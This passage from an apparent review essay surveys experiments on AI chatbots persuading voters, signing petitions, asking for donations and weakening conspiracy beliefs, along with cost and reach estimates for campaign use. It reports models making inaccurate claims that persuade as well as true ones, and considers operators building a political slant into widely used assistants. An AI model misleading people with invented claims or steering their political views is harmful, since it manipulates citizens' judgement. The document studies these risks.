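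Waldron reports that in conversations about policy, the model that supported Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. The one that supported Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, with 1,530 and 2,118 participants respectively, the models moved opposing voters by about ten points.

Talking about a candidate's policies worked better than talking about their personality, and the models became far less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts. Tailoring the message to the voter produced no detectable gain. In all three countries, models arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones. Politically balanced groups of ordinary people confirmed this pattern, so it doesn't seem to come from biased fact-checking.

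Waldron puts the larger American effect at roughly four times that of advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. This is only a rough guide, because it compares people who had agreed to a conversation with people in a different study who watched a short film. Argyle (2025), in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, concludes that AI is very good at changing minds on a typical political issue, "but likely not superhuman". She notes that it did worst in the highly polarised United States and on candidates, because voters already have clear cues about them from their parties. A further experiment fits this reading. It tested a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, and the shift reached double figures, according to Vargiu and Nai (2025) in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*.

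A shift of a few points on a scale doesn't necessarily change a vote. Free Malaysia Today's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) quotes Rand as saying that about one in ten respondents in Canada and Poland switched their voting intention, and about one in 25 in the United States. Respondents reported these intentions just after talking with the chatbot, and Rand warned that they aren't the same as votes.

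### AI against debaters and canvassers

None of this shows whether AI persuades better than a person would. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) summarises a pooled analysis of seven studies from 2023 to 2025, which found AI and people about equally persuasive on average, with large differences between studies.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) set a much harder test in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In four experiments with 18,978 conversations, they randomly matched 6,923 participants with either an AI model or a human persuader, without telling them which. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral subject. The first three experiments covered ten British policy proposals, and the researchers gave the models the instruction that had worked best in the *Science* study, which was to concentrate on facts.

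The human side included 132 ordinary members of an online panel and 87 of the best performers from a persuasion tournament that began with 1,154 people. It also included 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations each, and 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had three weeks' notice and did about eight hours of paid research. They earned a bonus for each conversation based on how well they did against the AI, and the best of them could win £1,000.

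| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion, against the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary panel members | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Best tournament performers | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

No individual human reached the AI's average. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to humans, depending on the group of humans.

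The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI, see which of their own conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written at any point. They then made about 50% more claims per conversation. Their results improved by only one point, which could be chance, and they still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

Making the AI write shorter, slower replies had a much larger effect. Normally it wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and pace, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, give or take 1.7 points.

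In this experiment, the AI out-persuaded people because it could say six times as much without making anyone wait, which is an advantage in typed conversation. It was no better than a good debater at choosing what to say in 50 words. The experiment may have exaggerated the gap, because the human persuaders could not paste in prepared text or start typing before their partner had replied. A campaign volunteer with a file of ready answers could do both.

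Speech should remove much of AI's speed advantage, since people can listen to only so many words a minute. But in *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), spoken conversations with a model still shifted people's opinions, even when the model had no instructions to persuade them. The speaker's apparent sex seems to matter little. *Researchers used AI phone calls* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment in which 4,300 American adults discussed politics by phone with an AI, and a male voice was no more persuasive than a female one.

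### How much models and instructions differ

AI models differ in how persuasive they are. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared seven commercial models from 2025 in two experiments with 19,145 participants. The topics were a $15 minimum wage and cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants. They counted how many people supported the position afterwards, so their figures can't be compared with shifts on a 100-point scale.

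In the first experiment, AI conversations raised support for the tuition policy by 20.3 percentage points over a control group, and a campaign-style video raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the gain from AI conversations was 13.6 points. The researchers' own video on that issue failed to play, so they adapted an estimate of 5.9 points for an advertisement from an earlier study. The videos lasted a minute at most, while a typical conversation ran to seven turns and more than 600 words from the chatbot, so part of the difference may come from the extra time and attention.

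In the second experiment, each chatbot argued against what the participant already believed. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 18.7 points, GPT-5 15.6, Google's Gemini 3 14.7 and xAI's Grok 4 11.8. The ranking was similar on both topics, with Claude first and Grok usually last.

The wording of the instructions could matter about as much as the choice of model. Chen and colleagues reused the *Science* study's instruction to concentrate on facts. It raised Claude's effect from 17.4 points to 20.3 and Grok's from 10.4 to 13.7, but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. That 9.4-point drop is nearly as large as the 10-point gap between GPT-5 and Grok without the instruction.

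When they analysed 4,790 of the conversations, they also found that citing sources and numbers had no clear association with changes of opinion. Urging the user to do something, such as calling a representative, had the strongest association. This doesn't prove that such appeals work, because a model may make them mostly to users who are already changing their minds. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that more facts always make a model more persuasive. The Hackenburg studies found a strong link between facts and persuasion, but it may depend on which models researchers test and on what those models do when told to use facts.

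### From opinions to actions

Opinions have little effect on a government unless people act on them. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested whether AI could persuade people in Britain to sign real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, electoral reform and animal welfare. The study collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 people. Participants talked for about seven minutes with a model that argued for a petition or, in the control group, with one that discussed a neutral topic. A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, agreed to receive updates from the organisation and submitted the form.

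Conversations with the AI raised the share of participants who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and by 19.7 in the second. In the first, participants also gave the organisation behind the petition about eight pence more from a small bonus.

The methods that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. Neither is statistically distinguishable from zero. Focusing on facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of the eight for getting signatures, though it still increased signing by 16.2 points. Letting the model combine all the techniques increased it by 23.7.

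These correlations compare methods rather than people, so a person's opinion may still affect whether they sign. They also come from only 15 and eight data points, and the eight strategies all produced fairly similar numbers of signatures, so a moderate correlation could have gone undetected. The safer conclusion is that ranking models or techniques by how much they change opinions may be a poor guide to how much they change behaviour.

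The researchers offer the plausible explanation that the AI changed some people's minds and prompted others to act on views they already held. In a further analysis, opinions shifted mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it. Mobilising supporters may matter more to a government in the short run, because it can multiply the demands on officials without changing public opinion.

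AI also did well when asking for money. In the last experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate some of it to Save the Children. The AI competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 per cent of the bonus and the AI by 21.3 per cent, a lead of nearly 15 pence. In this case the model did rely on facts, but about what a donation achieves rather than the issue in general.

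Signing a petition takes a minute and an email address, and the pound was money participants had just received. Neither experiment tested a demanding or repeated action, such as a monthly donation or a vote in a real election.

### How long the effects last

In a follow-up to the *Science* study after a month, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained. In the election experiments, about a third of the effect remained after a month, according to Vargiu and Nai.

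Most of the persuasive effect had faded by the longest follow-up. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 people from their policy experiments for their views again, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. When participants in the charity experiment received another £1 after about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much they gave.

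These figures support the sceptics' expectation that effects fade, and they suggest that a conversation in spring would have little effect on an election in autumn. But 1.9 points is a large effect to remain after a single chat of about 15 minutes. Its persistence also weakens the argument that participants were just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear, since few people would keep that up for months.

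Barnes's argument about companions and assistants depends on whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. Regular contact could have a large effect if each conversation produced a lasting two-point shift and these shifts accumulated. But if a second conversation only restored what had faded since the first, the effect would never grow much beyond its initial size. The follow-ups measured what remained after brief encounters, so they can't distinguish between these possibilities.

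### Whether moving people with facts is manipulation

*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject. By that standard, a chatbot that persuades by offering more facts looks better than one that plays on fears or hidden weaknesses, and the experiments found little sign that such tricks work best. Two findings undermine this favorable view.

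People did not tell true claims from false ones. In the contest with human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relation between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and the participant's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. False claims were linked as closely as true ones to the feeling of having learned a lot. The total number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could in principle have inspected the reasons they were given, but during the conversation they mostly did not, or could not, sort the good from the bad.

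The other concerns why the number of claims matters. The researchers give three possible explanations, which their data can't separate. Each claim may add a little weight, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person, or people may take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. In the first two cases people are responding to the content, which is rational persuasion if the claims are true. In the third they are responding to the number of claims, and a model that exploits this bypasses their judgement even if every claim is true.

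Speed could make this worse by leaving people no time to think of objections. Psychologists generally find that opinions formed without much thought fade sooner, but the AI's effects faded no faster than the human persuaders' did. This is evidence against the idea that the AI simply overwhelmed people, but it is weak because the remaining effects are too small to compare precisely.

A chatbot that changes someone's mind with an invented statistic has manipulated them, even if the campaign behind it asked only for facts, because manipulation need not be intended. A typical conversation in the *Science* study would contain four or five true claims and perhaps one false one, with no way to tell which of them moved the reader. Even a fully accurate conversation presents one side, and as Rand told Waldron, "arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission". The experiments therefore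 measure AI persuasion well, but they cannot show how much of it was manipulation.

### Warnings, rivals and paid attention

In nearly all of these experiments, participants heard the AI argue one side for ten minutes and then reported their opinions, without hearing a reply from a rival chatbot, a sceptical friend or a hostile newspaper. The results are therefore closer to the effect of a speech than to that of a debate. If an equally persuasive opponent had spoken to the same participants, the two effects might have largely cancelled out, as the sceptics predict.

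Some studies find that warnings and corrections can reduce AI's persuasive effect. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss with ChatGPT an economic misconception they held. ChatGPT was less persuasive when participants had first read that it was politically biased. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a short general warning before the chat also offers some protection. Costello and colleagues were able to reverse the effect of a chatbot that had promoted a conspiracy theory by correcting its claims afterwards.

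Just knowing where a message comes from seems to matter less. Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that labelling messages as AI-generated does not make them less persuasive, and *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) finds that a model's supposed country of origin makes no difference. Perhaps people discount a persuader when they suspect its motives, but not merely because it is a machine or foreign. If so, political attacks on chatbots could protect the public from misleading chatbots but also make it harder for accurate ones to correct mistakes.

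The debaters and canvassers were also typing to strangers when they lost to AI, so we can infer little about how persuasive a chatbot would be compared with a friend, a doctor or a trusted local politician.

Finally, the researchers paid participants, who had volunteered for online surveys, to read what the chatbot wrote. In the contest with debaters, they spent a median of 14 minutes doing so. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, thinks AI's advantage over professionals probably does not carry over to the outside world. A campaign would first have to find people willing to discuss politics with its chatbot for about 15 minutes without pay.

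## Field experiments on mass persuasion and the problem of reach

Political scientists have often tested persuasion in field experiments on people who weren't paid to listen, and the results are the sceptics' best evidence. In a typical experiment, a real campaign lists the voters it wants to win over and sends its usual letters, callers or canvassers to all but a randomly chosen part of the list. Researchers then compare how the two groups vote. Unlike a paid survey, this comparison reflects the effects of unopened letters, rival messages and the weeks that pass before election day.

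### Letters, phone calls and visits

Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, pooled 40 field experiments from the United States. Campaign contact within two months of a general election changed the vote of about one person in 800 (0.13 percentage points). The margin of error includes zero, and its upper end is about one person in 175.

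Voters may ignore a letter, so Kalla and Broockman also ran nine studies with Working America, an organisation whose canvassers visit people at home. They asked each voter which issue mattered most and then discussed the candidates' records on it. In nearly all the studies, the visits had no detectable effect on which candidate people supported on election day. In the laboratory contest with AI, professional canvassers had shifted opinions by 6.9 points. Those canvassers were discussing policies rather than candidates, but the contrast suggests that much of a laboratory effect can disappear in a real campaign.

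Timing mattered too. Contact more than two months before the election raised a candidate's support by about two points when researchers measured it immediately, though this estimate was imprecise, and the gain had disappeared when they measured again later. Kalla and Broockman argue that another message adds little in the final weeks because voters already know each candidate's party and have heard both sides' arguments.

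This is a stronger argument for scepticism than the claim that rival campaigns cancel out. In these experiments the opposing campaign didn't know which voters were in the control group, so it couldn't aim its reply at those in the treatment group. The average effect was close to zero even without an opponent's response. The finding covers only contact and advertising, so a candidate who changes position or gets better press coverage might still win many votes.

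### Months of online advertising

Some campaigners object that these experiments expose people to too little campaigning. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) tested much heavier exposure. Acronym, a left-leaning organisation, spent $8.9 million over eight months of 2020 on social media advertising against Donald Trump and for Joe Biden in five battleground states. It targeted voters who seemed persuadable and knew relatively little about politics. The researchers compared 1,711,547 of these voters, who saw an average of 754 ads each, with a control group of 287,735.

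Turnout was 0.06 percentage points lower among those who saw the ads, a difference that could easily be chance. The ads seemed to raise turnout by 0.4 points among people who leaned towards Biden and lower it by 0.3 points among those who leaned towards Trump. *Errata for A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* puts the spending at $4.46 per voter, so each additional Biden-leaning voter cost roughly $1,100. But the researchers could see only whether people voted, and the ads may also have led some to switch candidates.

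In *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues took the opposite approach and removed ads. For the six weeks before the 2020 election, Meta replaced all political ads with other ads in the Facebook and Instagram feeds of randomly chosen users. The experiments included 36,906 people on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram. Facebook users in the control group saw an average of 23 political ads a week.

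Removing the ads had no detectable effect on turnout, opinions of the candidates, political knowledge or polarisation. It also had no detectable effect on whether people thought elections were free and fair. Few other studies have directly tested whether advertising damages acceptance of results. The researchers could rule out effects above 0.043 standard deviations on polarisation and perceived legitimacy. For comparison, Americans' dislike of the opposing party has grown by about half that amount each year since 1978.

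The experiment is weaker evidence about persuasion than these figures suggest. Most presidential ads went to the party's own supporters, and 46 per cent of those on Facebook asked for donations, while only 26 per cent tried to persuade. The estimate for vote choice is also less precise. Removing all political ads could have changed the margin between Trump and Biden by up to about 2.7 points without the researchers detecting it, which is more than enough to decide a close election. Allcott and colleagues also calculate that $1,000 of advertising could have gained a party as many as 30 net votes, so small effects may still have been worth paying for.

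Covert advertising may work differently. *Digital voter suppression ads tied to lower election turnout* (Petrova, 2026) describes research on undisclosed ads that discouraged particular demographic groups from voting in 2016. People who saw these ads were less likely to vote. The ads were not randomly assigned, so the advertisers may have targeted people who were already unlikely to vote. Still, the 2020 experiments provide little evidence about ads of this kind.

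### What it costs to start a conversation

A message's total effect depends on how many people it reaches and how persuasive it is. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that reach varies far more than persuasiveness. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but the most persuasive messages are rarely ten times as persuasive as average ones. The laboratory results fit this argument. In the contest with human persuaders, AI moved opinions by 12.9 points, less than three times as much as ordinary members of the public did. A campaign that tripled its persuasiveness but reached a tenth as many people would have less total effect than before.

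Voters have to reply to a chatbot, whereas a television ad plays whether or not anyone wants it. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) therefore estimated both the cost of finding an audience and the effect on it. In a survey experiment, a chatbot and a three-minute video of a teacher each raised support for cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants by about 13 points. About five points remained after five weeks.

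The researchers then tried to recruit people to talk to a chatbot. When they advertised on Meta's platforms without paying participants, each conversation cost $3.68. Offering people $1 to take part reduced this to $2.64, and using Prolific, a company that supplies paid survey participants, reduced it to $2.39. If each conversation had the lasting five-point effect from the survey, persuading one additional person would take 20 conversations and cost $48 to $74. They estimated that YouTube ads that viewers can't skip would cost $100 per person persuaded.

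This comparison strongly favours the chatbot. The researchers asked 12 experts how much of a video's effect in a survey would survive in the real world. The median answer was 14 per cent and the lowest was 1 per cent, and they used the lowest. For the chatbot, they assumed that the whole effect would survive. They acknowledge both choices, but the result depends on them almost entirely:

| Share of the survey effect that survives | Cost per person persuaded by video | Cost per person persuaded by chatbot |
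|---|---|---|
| Video 1%, chatbot 100% (Chen and colleagues) | $100 | $48–74 |
| Both 14% | about $7 | about $340–530 |
| Both 1% | $100 | $4,800–7,400 |

We should probably discount a chatbot's effect less than a video's, because anyone who answers a chatbot is paying some attention. But the people recruited through Meta engaged less with the chatbot than the paid survey participants did. PsyPost's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* adds that people may regard an AI as more neutral when they meet it in a scientific study. Newer models, however, are more persuasive than the ones in this experiment. We therefore can't tell which method is cheaper. All of these prices are for support on a policy, which is easier to win than a vote for a presidential candidate.

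The evidence on scale is stronger. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering $1, only 73 (0.9 per cent) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. Chen and colleagues calculate that showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million such conversations and win over 57,000 people (0.04 per cent of those who saw it). Prolific has only about 110,000 active users in the United States, so a campaign that hired all of them would gain about 5,500 votes.

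### AI text messages in the 2026 campaigns

Campaigns have since begun to use chatbots on real voters. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in 2026, Defend Our Courts, a group aligned with the Democrats, texted people it had identified as undecided, inviting them to ask a "virtual assistant" about the candidate Chris Taylor. According to Wisconsin Public Radio, the group said that it texted more than 1.1 million people and that over 10,000 responded. The response rate was again about 0.9 per cent, this time without any payment to respondents. Deseret News (2026) reports that the conversations took place in under three weeks, and that the company behind the chatbot had trained it on Taylor's voting history and policy positions.

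Taylor won easily, but without a control group nobody can say whether the chatbot contributed. Other campaigns adopted the method before the midterm elections in November, including that of Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia, who told CBS News he was "personally pretty against AI" (*Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, 2026). Some people in the political texting business told NPR that AI would revolutionise campaigning, while others said political texts are a limited and annoying tool that AI won't improve (*Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*, 2026).

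Ordinary text messages offer a rough comparison. Northeastern Global News reports in *Political texts can boost voter turnout but only slightly, study finds* that texts raised turnout by 0.25 percentage points in a field experiment during the 2018 midterms, or 2.5 additional voters for every 1,000 people texted. Recipients did not have to reply for the texts to have this effect.

There appears to be no published field trial of how AI texting affects votes. *Deep canvassing with automated conversational agents* (Offer-Westort, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It tests a social media chatbot that tries to reduce prejudice against transgender people. A trial in which a campaign texts some voters and not others would probably fail to detect a realistic effect. If 1 per cent of people reply and each conversation has a lasting effect of five points, the average effect on everyone texted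 is 0.05 points. That is less than half the standard error in Aggarwal and colleagues' experiment, which had two million voters. A campaign could learn more by waiting for people to reply and then randomly assigning them to either a chatbot that argues for the candidate or one that only explains how to vote.

### Multiplying effect, reach and persistence

We can estimate how far a persuasive AI would move a whole population by multiplying its effect on people who talk to it, the share of the population who do so, and the share of the effect that lasts. If a conversation moves people by ten points, 2 per cent of the population takes part and a third of the effect remains, the average shift is 10 × 0.02 × 1/3, or about 0.07 points. If 30 per cent take part, the average shift is one point.

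| Case | Effect on those who talk | Reach | Share retained | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign chatbot on a policy issue | 10 points | 2% | one third | 0.07 points |
| Campaign chatbot for a US presidential candidate | 3.9 points | 1% | one third | 0.01 points |
| Widely used assistant that argues one side | 10 points | 30% | one third | 1 point |
| The same assistant, five to ten months later | 10 points | 30% | 15% | 0.45 points |

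Researchers have measured the effect and how long it lasts, but only among paid participants. The 15 per cent figure comes from the longest follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, and the other figures come from the earlier laboratory experiments on policies and candidates.

The 2 per cent for reach is a guess, but the responses in Wisconsin and on Meta suggest that it is high for a campaign's own chatbot. The 30 per cent is also a guess, and it is the number we know least about because there is no comparable measurement to support it. Since it is 15 times as large, it accounts for nearly all the disagreement about the size of the effect.

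If a shift of 0.07 percentage points translated directly into votes, it would move about 7,000 people in an electorate of ten million, which could matter only in an extremely close race. A one-point shift would decide more elections, but it is still far from mass conversion.

The calculation assumes that people who talk to a chatbot are typical of the population. Those who answer a political text may follow politics closely and have already made up their minds, which would reduce the effect. The calculation also leaves out opposing messages, which would reduce the effect further, and people who repeat what they heard to friends, which would increase it.

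Repeated conversations could matter more than any of these. If someone talked to a persuasive AI once a month, each conversation added ten points, and a third of the accumulated effect survived until the next one, the effect would level off at 15 points just after each conversation and five points just before the next. With 30 per cent reach, the average shift would vary between 1.5 and 4.5 points. These figures are probably too high, because people who have already heard an argument have less reason to move when they hear it again. Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) write in *Dynamic Persuasion* that researchers and pundits have generally accepted that the effects of partisan media build up with repetition. It is still unknown whether this is true of chatbots.

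### Assistants that already have an audience

Those who worry about AI have a good reply to the reach argument, which is that campaigns have to buy attention, while people already choose to consult assistants. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate of 121 million daily users for six of the leading chatbots in March 2025, and use has grown a great deal since. An assistant that answers questions about an election can therefore reach people without sending a million texts in the hope of 10,000 replies.

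People who use an assistant, most often for help with writing, don't necessarily encounter political persuasion from it. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will still consume relatively little political news even when AI is widespread, and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain hard to achieve. The relevant measure of reach is the share of people who discuss a contested question with an assistant, which can't be inferred from the number of daily users.

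The ten-point effect also came from models instructed to argue for one side as persuasively as they could. A general-purpose assistant normally has no such instructions. It may still influence people, but probably less. If its slant had a tenth of the effect of deliberate persuasion, which is also a guess, the one-point shift in the table would fall to 0.1 points.

The reply is therefore strongest when whoever controls a popular assistant uses it to persuade. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* similarly warns that states which control AI development may build their preferred narratives into the technology. A company could do the same. Such an operator would have the large audience that campaigns lack and, unlike the operators of ordinary assistants, would instruct its assistant to persuade. Its rivals couldn't easily reach the same users to respond. Field experiments on leaflets and advertisements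 can't rule this out, because none of the campaigns they tested was in that position.

### Where a small average hides larger effects

Kalla and Broockman's near-zero result applies to general elections, in which most voters can rely on a candidate's party. Campaign contact moved votes by an average of 3.2 points on ballot measures, which don't carry a party label, and 4.5 points in primaries, where all the candidates belong to the same party. The estimates for primaries varied so much, however, that the margin of error includes zero. The laboratory studies of AI show a similar pattern. AI persuasion may therefore matter most in local referendums, party primaries and disputes over technical policies, where voters start with weak opinions and journalists pay less attention.

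Even in general elections, some voters are easier to persuade than others. Working America ran early experiments to find out which groups responded to its canvassers, then concentrated on them. Scholars Strategy Network's *What Campaigns Need to Know About the Difficulty of Persuading* (2017) reports that in one state this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing voters by polling, experience and intuition. Kalla and Broockman caution that the method works only in some elections and takes considerable resources. AI could reduce the resources needed, since a chatbot can run thousands of conversations and record how each person responds. The campaign gains by choosing whom to talk to rather than by tailoring arguments to individuals, which added little in the laboratory.

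Averages are also a poor measure of effects on people who are ready to act. In the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, talking to an AI raised the share of participants who signed by 12.8 to 19.7 percentage points, mostly among people who already agreed with the petition. If the 10,000 people who answered the Wisconsin texts had responded the same way to a petition, the chatbot would have produced about 1,300 to 2,000 additional signatures. That is less than 0.2 per cent of the people who received a text, too few for a survey of public opinion to detect, but a town council or a small agency would notice 2,000 new signatures in three weeks.

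## Experiments in which AI informs people or helps them agree

People who ask a chatbot about politics usually want information rather than campaign messages. If the answers are mostly right and similar for everyone, AI could make a society easier to govern. Citizens would judge policies on better information, and those who disagreed would at least share the same facts.

### The argument that chatbots pull people together

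In *Pro-social media*, the journalist Dylan Matthews sorts communication technologies by their effect on people's sense of reality. Diverging media, such as social media, multiply the versions of events that people see. Converging media, such as American television news when there were only three networks, bring those versions closer together. He expects chatbots to be converging because a model behaves much the same for everyone until a user gives it a lot of context, and because rival companies train their models on similar data.

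After a US immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in her car in Minneapolis, Elon Musk claimed on his platform X that she had tried to run people over. According to Vox's *AI could reverse social media’s worst consequence* (2026), a user then asked Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company, about the claim, and it contradicted Musk. Matthews found that rival chatbots gave similar answers to questions about the shooting.

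The British philosopher Dan Williams goes further in his essay *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion* (2026). Social media moved influence from experts and editors to the public, and he thinks chatbots will move some of it back. He calls them "a technocratising force", a phrase quoted in Roper's *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (2026). According to Hvylya's *LLMs as new intelligence bureaus*, Williams compares chatbots to the expert bodies that the journalist Walter Lippmann proposed a century ago to assemble facts for a public that could not check them firsthand.

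Vox gives two reasons to expect this. First, AI companies earn money from useful work, and a law firm won't pay for a model that gets case law wrong, but it is hard to build a model that reasons carefully about contracts and carelessly about vaccines. Second, a chatbot answers every follow-up question without irritation, usually in private, so a user can admit a mistake without losing face.

Both writers concede that they are speculating. The most direct evidence Vox cites is a study of 1.6 million fact-checking requests that X users sent to Grok and a rival chatbot, Perplexity. The two chatbots agreed in most cases and strongly disagreed in a small fraction. Grok also agreed with professional fact-checkers about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other, but only when the researchers used it through its developer interface, which is not how people on X use it. Agreement between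 chatbots is also weak evidence of accuracy, because models with similar training may make the same mistakes.

### Conversations that weaken conspiracy beliefs

In the best-known experiment on AI correcting false beliefs, from 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it, then had GPT-4 argue against it. Belief fell by about a fifth on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. Many psychologists had expected evidence to have little effect, because they assumed believers were protecting an identity or a grievance.

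Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, looked for the cause of the effect by changing one feature of the conversation at a time in two experiments with 2,193 Americans. The effect persisted when they told participants that the AI would try to change their minds, when they called the exchange a debate, and when they roughly halved the length of the replies. It also persisted when they replaced the conversation with a single message tailored to the participant's reasons. Only telling the AI to persuade without evidence or argument substantially weakened it. This suggests that participants were mostly responding to reasons rather than deferring to a machine they thought impartial.

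A new conspiracy theory is harder to argue against, because nobody has yet gathered the evidence against it. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments run within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The participants, 472 in the first experiment and 1,042 in the second, already held conspiratorial views about the event. Some talked with a model that argued against those views, some read a list of the known facts, and some discussed an unrelated subject with the model.

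The conversation lowered belief on a 100-point scale by 7.0 points after the Trump shooting and 7.5 after Kirk's death, compared with the unrelated chat. Compared with the list of facts, it lowered belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points. Relative to how much people's beliefs vary, these effects are well under half the size of those for established theories. In the Trump case, where almost nothing was known about the gunman's motives, the model relied less on facts and more often urged people to wait for better information.

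A fixed list had little effect but a single tailored message worked well, so AI's advantage may come from answering each person's own reasons rather than from holding a conversation. This conclusion is tentative because the two studies covered different conspiracy theories.

The evidence is mixed on whether these conversations make people more careful about later events. A second attempt on Trump's life came two months after the first, and participants who had debated the first attempt with the AI had about half the odds of believing that only a select few would ever know the truth about the second. After Kirk's death, the researchers asked about a mass shooting at a church in Michigan, and the earlier conversation had made no detectable difference. That conversation did lower belief in general conspiracy theories by about three points a month later.

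Talking someone out of a false story doesn't automatically make them believe the authorities, a finding that may matter more for governability. The conversations raised trust in the official account of Kirk's assassination by about five points compared with the unrelated chat, but the difference from the list of facts was within the margin of error. They did not detectably raise trust in the official account of the Trump shooting, perhaps because there was no clear official account.

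### People who resist

In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) object that these experiments define persuasion too narrowly, as a change in a rating a few minutes later. The ratings don't measure whether people afterwards check claims, look for different sources or behave differently. The treatment also isn't fixed. In the 2024 study, a one-paragraph prompt produced 1.4 million words of conversation, and the researchers had no control over how the model argued.

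Wardle and colleagues read the transcripts, focusing on participants who resisted. Some thought the AI naively believed whatever officials had written down. Others were furious, and one wrote, "I can't argue with a computer." The researchers worry that such people may come away with firmer beliefs and a lasting suspicion of chatbots.

An average could easily hide this hardening. If nine people in ten became ten points less certain of a conspiracy theory and the tenth became ten points more certain, the average would still fall by eight points. But Wardle and colleagues only suggest that hardening is possible and do not measure it, and the Kirk experiment provides some evidence against it, because the conversation worked somewhat better on people whose belief was stronger at the start. The criticism about time and behaviour is harder to answer. A government needs people to accept a vaccine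 or an election result, and a lower rating on a slider is only an indirect sign that they will.

### Chatbots against internet search

In these experiments, researchers told the AI which belief to attack. In *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) studied the more ordinary case of people looking things up. They first surveyed 2,499 British adults just after the general election of July 2024. About a third of chatbot users had used one to research politics or current affairs before the vote, which would be up to 13 per cent of eligible voters. When asked instead to list their sources of political information, 9 per cent of people named chatbots, compared with 54 per cent for television and 36 per cent for social media. Even 9 per cent is about ten times the response rate of the campaign chatbots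 in Wisconsin and on Meta's platforms.

In the main experiment, 1,147 people researched two of four subjects (climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19) with either a chatbot or a search engine. Before and after, they rated their agreement with true and false statements on a seven-point scale. Research widened the gap between their ratings of true and false statements by about a quarter of a point, almost equally with either tool. Chatbot users finished in about 18 minutes, compared with about 20 for search engine users.

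The result is less precise than the paper's title suggests. The researchers decided in advance to treat a difference of up to 0.05 points as negligible, but their data are compatible with anything from a chatbot disadvantage of 0.09 points to an advantage of 0.13. That range rules out the chatbot being far worse than search, but it could still be anywhere from about a third less effective to 50% more effective.

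The comparison with search also tests only part of the convergence argument, which is mainly about replacing social media. According to this experiment, people gain little by asking a chatbot instead of searching the web. Luettgau and colleagues did not test what happens when people ask a chatbot instead of believing a viral post, and the gain there may be large.

### Machines that help groups agree

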